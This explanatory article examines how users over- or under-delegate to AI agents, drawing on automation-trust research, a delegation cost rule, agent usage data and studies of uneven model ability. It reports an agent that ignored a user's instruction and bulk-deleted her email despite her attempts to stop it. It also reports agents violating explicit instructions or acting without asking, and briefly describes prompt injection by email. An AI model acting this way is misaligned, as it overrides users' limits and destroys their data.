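# Over-Delegation to AI Agents: How Users Misjudge What Agents Can Safely Do

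## What it means to delegate to an AI agent, and when delegation is a mistake

A user over-delegates to an AI agent by giving it more of a task, more access or less supervision than its reliability and the consequences of its errors justify. An AI agent uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT) to carry out a task in several steps with tools, files, websites or accounts. People use agents to write and run software, send email and manage accounts. The opposite error, under-delegation, is withholding a task from an agent, or supervising it closely, when the agent is reliable enough to make that wasteful. Long before language models existed, researchers studied both errors in people who worked with autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers.

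### From answering to acting

Clearing an inbox shows the difference between an agent and a chatbot. A chatbot user pastes in a list of messages and asks which ones to delete. The chatbot suggests some, and the user rejects two of the suggestions and deletes the rest by hand. A mistaken suggestion does no harm until the user acts on it.

An agent starts from an instruction such as "clear out the old mail". The instruction doesn't specify what counts as old, whether to keep receipts, or whether "clear out" means archive or delete, so the agent's model fills in those details. The agent logs in with a credential (a password, token or key that lets software act on an account) and searches for messages. It then runs a command that moves a batch of them to the trash, reads the result, and searches again. It writes the user a summary only after it has removed the mail.

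A user who delegates therefore hands over both the execution of a task and some discretion over how to do it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) that users cannot avoid giving this discretion, because their instructions are short and under-specified. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include accepting an AI's answer without revision. A user who asks for ideas and then edits or discards them has only consulted the AI. Delegating to an agent hands over more than accepting an answer does, because the agent's output is often an action it has already taken.

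A user who hands an inbox over to an AI agent makes three decisions, often without separating them: which task to delegate, how closely to watch, and what access to grant. The task might be to suggest deletions or to carry them out. The user might approve each batch, check once an hour, or read only the final summary. The agent might be allowed only to read email, or also to delete and send it. Being careful in one decision does not make up for being careless in another.

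In an account reposted by the programmer Willison (2026), Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described what happened when she let an agent work on her inbox in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it to take no action until she said so. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Messages from her phone did not stop it, so she ran to the computer. The task was modest, but the agent had the power to delete mail, which it did not need in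 order to make suggestions, and she was monitoring it from a device that could not stop it.

### Trust, reliance and their mismatch

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever remains. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An employer who required staff to run every inbox through an agent, and gave them no time to check the results, would fit their description of abuse, and the unchecked deletions that followed would be misuse.

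Over-delegation is close to misuse, and under-delegation is close to disuse. The comparison is weakest on access because older automated systems worked within a fixed set of actions, as Mittal and colleagues point out, whereas an agent with a login can in principle do anything the login permits. A user can grant an agent too much access before relying on it for anything.

Trust is also different from reliance, and a user can have one without the other. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behavior, which with an AI agent means handing over the task and accepting the result without checking it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior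 only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system but still do the work by hand because setting it up takes too long. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance independently of trust, so a trust questionnaire cannot establish whether anyone checked the agent's work.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trusting a system beyond its capabilities is overtrust, which leads to misuse, while trusting it less than its capabilities warrant is distrust, which leads to disuse. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential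 benefit.

Calibration alone is a coarse measure, so Lee and See add two others. Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user with poor resolution trusts an excellent agent and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is whether the user trusts the system for a particular function at a particular time or trusts it as a whole. A user with high specificity might let an agent sort email newsletters but not reply to a lawyer, and would reconsider both decisions after a software update.

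Users do seem to trust an agent more with some tasks than with others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. On a five-point scale, their average trust was 3.10 for drafting and sending an email to a professor and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks, which included finding a deadline in a folder and planning a schedule. The sample is small, and the study did not compare attitudes with the agent's measured success rate on each task. It is therefore evidence that trust varied by task, but not that trust matched how well the agent performed.

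### A rule for deciding

Even perfectly calibrated trust does not settle whether to delegate. A user who knows that an agent succeeds nine times in ten still has to ask what the tenth case costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent completes the task in a way the user would accept, *B* the benefit of success, *L* the loss from an error, *M* the cost of supervision and *A* the value of doing the task oneself. Delegation is worthwhile when

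*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *M* > *A*

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) bases its model of AI-assisted work on a utility function of the same form. Solving for *p* gives the break-even reliability, (*A* + *L* + *M*) / (*B* + *L*).

A user might value a cleared inbox at $40, put the loss of an important message at $400, and spend $5 worth of time briefly checking the agent's work. If the alternative is leaving the inbox alone, valued at $0, delegation breaks even at a success rate of 405/440, or about 92%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time loses this user an average of $9 per attempt, even though that rate sounds dependable. At 95%, the user gains an average of $13.

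Now suppose that the owner notices every error and can undo it for $20. The break-even point falls to 25/60, or about 0.42, and an agent that fails more often than it succeeds becomes worth using. The result depends heavily on the word "every". An unnoticed error still costs $400, so the average loss depends on the share of errors that the owner catches:

| Share of errors noticed and undone | Average loss per error | Break-even reliability |
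|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | 0.92 |
| Half | $210 | 0.86 |
| Nine in ten | $58 | 0.64 |
| All | $20 | 0.42 |

An undo button helps little if the user rarely learns that there is something to undo.

The break-even point also depends on how much the owner would gain by doing the task without the agent. If the owner could clear the inbox by hand at a net value of $15, the break-even point rises from 0.92 to 0.95 when errors go unnoticed, and from 0.42 to 0.67 when the owner catches and reverses every error.

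The same arithmetic applies to supervision. Suppose close watching costs $30 instead of $5 and catches every error in time for the $20 repair. With an agent that is 90% reliable, close watching turns an average loss of $9 into a gain of $4. With one that is 97% reliable, it cuts the average gain from about $22 to about $8. Above roughly 93% reliability, the extra attention costs more than it saves, and a user who keeps paying for it is under-delegating. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that most people either over-trust agents and clean up messes or "micromanage every output". This is a practitioner's impression rather than a count, but the rule explains how both could be mistakes with the same agent.

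The terms of the rule correspond to features of a task that a user can often judge in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists criticality, verifiability and reversibility among these features. Criticality raises *L*, and verifiability lowers *M*. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible, and the framework recommends stricter controls on irreversible steps.

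The reliability term is harder to judge, since users seldom know *p*. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a user who knew the agent's error on each task would delegate whenever it fell below a threshold. A user who does not know the error would follow a more conservative rule, using a high estimate of it instead of the average. Under this rule, an inbox owner who puts the agent's reliability between 0.88 and 0.97 would act as if it were 0.88. The owner would then not delegate when mistakes cost $400 and go unnoticed, but would delegate when able to find and reverse them all for $20.

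It also matters whose losses go into the calculation. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker cannot spot the AI's errors, and doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort. Working by hand is worth 2.0 units to the worker and delegating is worth 3.1, so the worker delegates. The employer has more at stake in each task, and the value it gets from the work falls from 6.75 to 4.9. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation because it doesn't require the worker to misjudge the AI. If the worker could catch half of the AI's errors and redid those tasks, the success rate would rise to about 78%, higher than either achieves alone. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show that delegation can be justified for one party and not for another. When an error falls on an employer, a client or a stranger, that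 person's loss belongs in *L*.

### Hard cases

Because the rule concerns expected value, a single outcome cannot show whether a delegation was sound. If a user gives an agent with a 60% success rate full control of an inbox where each error costs $400 and goes unnoticed, the expected result is a loss of $141. The user has over-delegated even if the attempt goes well, as it will six times in ten. A user who hands the same inbox to an agent that is 98% reliable can expect a gain of about $26. That delegation is reasonable, even though the agent will still lose an important message once in fifty attempts.

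A user can over-delegate even with good reason to trust the agent. If a vendor's careful tests suggest that an agent is 98% reliable, but it is only 70% reliable on the user's inbox, the user has over-delegated, because the definition depends on the agent's actual reliability. This doesn't settle whether the user is to blame, since over-delegation describes only a poor fit between the authority the user granted and what the agent could do with it.

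A competent agent may also do something that nobody authorized. Participants in the study by Pochampally and colleagues mostly thought that the agent had written an adequate email, but all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step before sending as the riskiest part of the task. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. The agent arguably had permission to send, since the task included sending and one participant acknowledged having asked for it. Still, the reaction shows why *p* must count only outcomes the user would accept, in manner as well as in content. An agent that writes well but sends too early has a high success rate only if the user does not mind the early sending. Acceptability, unlike competence, depends on the user's wishes, and some mismatch with those wishes is tolerable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes that people routinely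 delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, because greater competence can outweigh the difference.

Other problems can cause the same damage as over-delegation. One is a vague instruction. If "clear out the old mail" leads a capable agent to delete last year's tax receipts, a clearer instruction might have prevented it, with the same agent, supervision and access. Another is an attack, in which a stranger sends an email containing commands for the agent and the agent follows them. The attacker causes the harm, though the access that the user granted limits how much the attacker can take. A third is an agent that disregards a clear limit. Mittal and colleagues classified 6,623 reports of failure in Reddit posts about agents. Violations of explicit instructions made up 13.0% of the reports, work outside the task 7.5%, and consequential actions taken without asking 4.2%. These figures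 are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail per task. They don't measure over-delegation either, because the researchers left out cases in which the agent simply lacked the ability to do the work, and those are among the plainest examples of handing over too much.

One incident can have several of these causes. Yue's instruction was clear, and the agent's failure to follow it was a defect in the agent. She had also given the agent a credential that allowed deletion, although the job required only reading. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted her mail even after losing the instruction.

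## How much people hand to agents, and what usage data can show

Yue's inbox is one case, but the companies that run agents hold records of millions of sessions. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, published figures on how long users let an agent work, how often they step in and how large the tasks are. These records show what users allowed but seldom whether the work was right, so they measure reliance much better than over-delegation.

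### The Claude Code records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers whole sessions of Claude Code. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not group these calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, its researchers had Claude, the company's own model, classify the transcripts instead of reading them.

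Anthropic measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline may be due to a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

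Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

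The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let an agent run from the start, and people who were disappointed with Claude Code had probably stopped using it. Part of the rise may therefore reflect which users remained rather than changes in their habits.

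### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic infers from its data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang." If so, under-delegation is widespread.

The longest turns lengthened steadily, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic reasons that turn length would have jumped if the models' ability alone had limited it, so other factors, such as users' trust or the ambition of their projects, must have helped keep turns short. That is plausible, but the trend would look the same if users had grown steadily less careful with an agent whose reliability hadn't changed. To show that the earlier caution was excessive, Anthropic would need to know the outcomes of the longer turns.

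Anthropic's data on its own staff do include outcomes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the best of the three pieces of evidence, although Claude judged the successes and Anthropic's employees are not typical users. But people whose reliance was well calibrated would also intervene less as the agent improved, so the data do not establish that users give agents less latitude than they can handle.

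The last piece of evidence is a comparison with tests by METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. If an agent did five hours' worth of human work in half an hour, there would be no gap between what it can do and what it was used for. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares newer figures, 55 minutes and 12 hours, and has the same problem.

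A 50% success rate is also a low standard. It would be good enough for the inbox owner in the earlier example only if the owner caught nearly every mistake and could easily undo it, and METR's tests do not measure what a particular user can check or repair. The median turn is weak evidence that users are too cautious, because someone who asks for a one-line fix and gets it in 45 seconds is not holding work back from the agent.

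Anthropic sells Claude Code and earns more when people use it more, so its conclusion suits its business. It also uses the findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. It does, however, list several rival explanations for its results. The overhang may well be real for some tasks, particularly those with good automatic tests. The published evidence shows that agents could run for longer than most users let them, but it doesn't establish how often users should allow this.

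A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring outcomes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and found at least one hard sign of success, such as a passing test or the user's explicit confirmation.

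The people who handed over more work per instruction also succeeded more often, which is some evidence that those who give agents more latitude can use it well. The evidence is limited because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one of its clues to expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Success rates also depend heavily on the measure. Sessions by intermediate and expert users reached at least partial success 91% to 92% of the time, roughly three times their rate of verified success. The difference consists of partial successes and work that looked finished but left no hard evidence of success. Anthropic did not observe whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

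### What an interruption shows

Anthropic treats the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. Part of the rise may be objections that would earlier have been recorded as refusals. A new user who dislikes a proposed command can refuse it when the agent asks for approval. Under auto-approve, the agent doesn't ask, so the user has to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

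Some interruptions are good supervision, but many are responses to problems, and some are neither. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% to users having received enough help to carry on alone.

Fewer interventions can be a sign that an agent is working well. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, found a strong negative correlation between how often the user had to correct an agent and how well the agent performed. Anthropic's staff likewise intervened less as success rates rose. More interventions therefore don't necessarily mean better oversight. Experienced users may still interrupt more skilfully, since both results concern differences in agents' performance rather than in users' skill at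 supervising them.

Suppose two users each interrupt their agent in 9% of turns. One has an agent that goes wrong in 10% of turns and stops it nearly every time. The other's agent goes wrong in 30% of turns, and the user misses at least two-thirds of the errors. A researcher couldn't tell these users apart by their interruption rates alone and would also need to know how many errors each let through.

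Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to record their work on public software projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. In those sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished. They interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Anthropic had found the opposite, that its agent asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Baumann's developers are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, which may explain some of the difference.

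The Stanford group also compared sessions by how much of the final code the agent wrote. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of it, a practice known as vibe coding. The share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. Vibe-coded projects may differ from the rest in other ways, and a scanner's warning is not always a real flaw. If the comparison is roughly right, though, pushback did not stop this kind of defect from getting through. Users correct the problems they notice, and a security flaw is easy to miss when the program works.

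### Larger tasks, and several at once

OpenAI's records suggest that the tasks people give Codex are quickly getting larger. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who sent at least one request estimated at more than one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

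People probably did begin giving Codex more ambitious tasks. The measure can also rise because people who send more requests have more chances to include a long one, but if the mix of requests had stayed the same, each user would have had to send about fourteen times as many to produce the increase in eight-hour tasks. The estimates are based on the text of each request, before any work began, so they do not show whether Codex succeeded.

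Some users also run several agents at once, which divides their attention. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. Inside the company, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more going at some point. Its users at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work on an average day, or three agents working around the clock, which is more than one person could watch as it happened. Earlier that month, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported a company figure that more than 60% of users ran more than one task at once at some point during the day. That is hard to reconcile with the study's figure of about one-third for outside users, though Johnston and colleagues counted only tasks in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and a looser definition would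 give a higher number. OpenAI sells Codex, and its study did not measure how carefully users checked the results.

Usage totals also don't show who gives agents more freedom. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that reported autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. If developers mainly matched an agent's freedom to what it did well, each would probably give it noticeably more freedom for some activities than for others. The pattern therefore suggests what Lee and See call low specificity. But developers also differ in their projects, their agents and their skill at spotting errors, so some may be right to delegate more in every activity. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits.

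### Outside software

Programmers are an unusual group to generalize from because they can often test an agent's work by running it. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Claude classified 73% of all calls as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a long task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Human involvement was also lower for complex goals (67% of calls) than for minimal ones (87%). Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

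Surveys include people who are missing from these records. The consultancy EY questioned more than 18,000 people in 23 markets for its 2026 survey. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports that 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. Ten percent had used an agent to buy something, and 11% had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. The 16% figure overstates the use of agents in the sense meant here because it also counts automatic refills of a shopping cart and rides in self-driving vehicles. Seven in ten respondents agreed that human oversight remains essential.

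In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.95 for medicine and physical health, and 1.51 for mental health. Participants wanted to hand over the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

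Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more willingness. Expected savings and past use of AI for the same task also went with more willingness, and worry about losing a fulfilling activity went with less. How much the task affected other people's well-being made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors, including the area of life. This is a little troubling, since the harm an error could do to others should influence the decision. But these are only correlations among answers about hypothetical tasks, and most of the respondents already knew AI well.

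Wheeler and colleagues say their respondents favor "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence for this preference is limited. When respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for a person. Others may have taken that control for granted, since the question did not ask about it. It is also unclear whether people who want to approve each important step would keep doing so after months of good results, given that Claude Code's most frequent users ran over 40% of their sessions without any approvals.

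## Uneven ability: why success on one task misleads about the next

Months of good results show how an agent handles the tasks it has already been given. To decide whether to give it a different kind of task, a user has to generalize, and most people learned to do that by dealing with other people. For example, a human assistant who can negotiate a contract by email can presumably also tell a tax receipt from a newsletter.

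A person who succeeds at a hard task will usually succeed at similar or easier ones, because people usually learn easy things before hard ones and use the same memory, attention and common sense for both. A language model learns from text and practice tasks, and nothing in that training guarantees that it will master the easy version of a task before the hard one. It can therefore succeed at some tasks that people find hard and fail at others that look similar or easier. Researchers call this uneven or jagged ability.

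An agent with uneven ability can fail at an easy task after succeeding at a hard one, and users feel safest trusting it with the easy task. A user who has watched an agent negotiate a contract will still watch closely when it first attempts something harder, but will see little reason to check how it filed the receipts. A mistake in the filing is therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

### How people generalize

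Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure how people use what they have seen a model get right or wrong to judge how it will do on another question. They call this inference the human generalization function.

They illustrate its importance with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. Yet a user who tries both may use the first only for arithmetic, where it is always right, and trust the second with all of mathematics. If the user's questions divide equally among the three subjects, the second model gets a third of them wrong. The better model does worse in use because the user wrongly assumes it can do single-variable calculus.

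Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, they followed patterns regular enough for a small language model to predict. The model's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

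Vafa and colleagues used the predicted beliefs to score how well people's expectations of eight models would match the models' actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When mistakes counted so heavily that a user would want to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The researchers conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when the stakes are high.

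That reversal is small, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on estimated beliefs. GPT-4 still scored highest at a 90% threshold, which is close to the 92% break-even point of the inbox owner in the earlier example. The scores are more informative than the ranking, because they show that seeing one answer gave people little help in telling where a model would fail. Someone who rated every question fifty-fifty would have scored 0.5 under equal weighting, so 0.569 is not much better than no opinion. At the strictest setting, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so they would have put the chance of a correct answer on those questions at a little over 60%.

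Users can usually judge an agent by more than one answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 Americans worked with the same simulated assistant on three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. They did ten rounds of each task, in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and showed participants the correct answer after every round.

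Participants carried their impressions from one task to the next. For every additional 10 points of accuracy they expected at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. By that estimate, someone who ended one task expecting 90% accuracy would start the next expecting roughly 20 points more than someone who ended it expecting 30%. Vafa's respondents mostly didn't change their beliefs when two questions were unrelated, but they had seen only one answer from an unnamed model. Participants here had ten rounds with one assistant, which is closer to a user's experience of an agent.

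Within each task, participants revised their first impressions in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, would have taken them. If an error should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 70%, a typical participant would have stopped at about 75%. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy also began with higher expectations.

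The researchers count any carry-over between tasks as a mistake because a rational user would start each new task afresh. This seems too strict, since an assistant that does well at one task may well do better than average at another. Carry-over is harmful when users start with an inflated belief about the assistant and correct it slowly. The problem may be worse with real agents, because their users often learn of an error late or not at all, whereas these participants saw the right answer every time.

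### The missing safe zone

A cautious user might adopt a simpler rule and trust a model only with easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this rule would work. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and ranked the questions by how likely people thought an average person was to get them wrong.

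The models got questions wrong more often the harder people expected them to be, but almost no level of difficulty was low enough to make errors improbable. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

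The newer models' errors were also harder to notice. Early models often failed by producing something that was plainly not an answer, while GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, and its wrong answers tended to be plausible. A second group of participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. The only tasks on which they missed few enough errors to be safe were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

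In a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on tasks that AI does well. On a problem that the researchers had chosen to be outside that range, consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The researchers called the boundary of what AI does well the "jagged technological frontier".

These results describe models released between 2020 and 2023. Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, and today's agents use both. An agent that can run code, for example, doesn't have to add 3,913 and 92 unaided. The old error rates are therefore a poor guide to a current agent's, and we need newer evidence to tell whether agents' abilities are still uneven.

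### The same model on short and long tasks

Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of short jobs on a desktop computer. The original OSWorld tasks typically take a person about two minutes, while the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) take a median of about 1.6 hours. One requires the agent to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The best configuration of Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of these longer tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

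Length accounts for some of the gap, because a long task offers more chances to fail. The designers also set out to build a test that current agents would find difficult. Neither explains why the agents failed in the ways they did. They lost track of stated constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped checks, but they seldom had trouble with clicking, typing or writing code. Tasks that people found easy were often hard for the agents. A user who watches an agent fill in a form flawlessly learns little about whether it will notice an email that makes the form out of date.

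Performance also depends on the software around the model. In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 keep track of long jobs using its finished documents and findings instead of its full history. Full completions on *OSWorld 2.0* rose from 17 tasks (15.7%) to 21 (19.4%). On a subset of 40 tasks, using a generic summary of the history cut completions from nine to six. Such a summary resembles the compaction that removed Summer Yue's instruction. Differences of three or four tasks could be partly chance, but a user who has had good results with one product still has only limited evidence about another that runs on the same model.

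Neither set of tests included a model newer than Opus 4.8, so the best current agents may do better.

### Good engineering, rejected research

The clearest recent example of agents having some skills without others comes from research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented computing hardware. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the software that Yue had used. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

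The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in OpenClaw. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

They nevertheless gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent had dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and never fundamentally changed direction after that. The researchers had told the agents to get automated reviews of their drafts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the flaws the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's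 nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

An employer would expect someone who can run hundreds of experiments in a week to respect a page limit and to start again when an approach is failing. Specialists could not predict the agents' mix of strengths either. Twelve of the study's collaborators forecast how the agents would do before seeing any results. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. Seven of 11 expected them to cherry-pick results, but the researchers found no significant misconduct of that kind. The forecasters were right to expect failure, giving a median 30% chance of even a weak acceptance, and ten of the 12 foresaw that the agents would take shortcuts. But someone who supervised the agents according to these forecasts would have spent much of the time watching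 for technical breakdowns and dishonesty, when the agents most needed help deciding what was worth pursuing.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex. That agent chose a more realistic dataset and spent its budget in just over two days, but it too ran weak experiments and produced nothing new.

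Earlier models showed a similar gap on automatically scored research tasks. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5 beat the existing methods it started from in only one of 15 runs. In that run, it also surpassed the published solution from a paper that a major conference had selected for special recognition. Someone who saw only that run would have expected far better results than the agent achieved in the other 14.

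### Will better models solve the problem?

Unevenness might disappear as models improve, and some evidence suggests that the remaining failures can at least become easier to anticipate. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models scored close to perfect, and different model families made the same mistakes on the hardest questions. The errors clustered in questions that required probability calculations or involved science that is still changing, so a geneticist could learn to check those answers in particular. However, the test was narrow and used only multiple-choice questions.

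Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent similar to the one in the research experiment had built and released an iPhone app on its own, even though it ran on an older model. Users can test whether an app works, but a research project requires repeated judgments about what is worth doing. If this difference holds more widely, users could learn to give agents more freedom on work with a clear test of success.

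Kirgis and colleagues observe that language models score near the maximum on difficult programming tests but not on SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions. They also report that, in separate tests, leading models have become more accurate but are still poor at recognizing which tasks they got right. Users therefore can't rely on an agent to tell them what it does badly.

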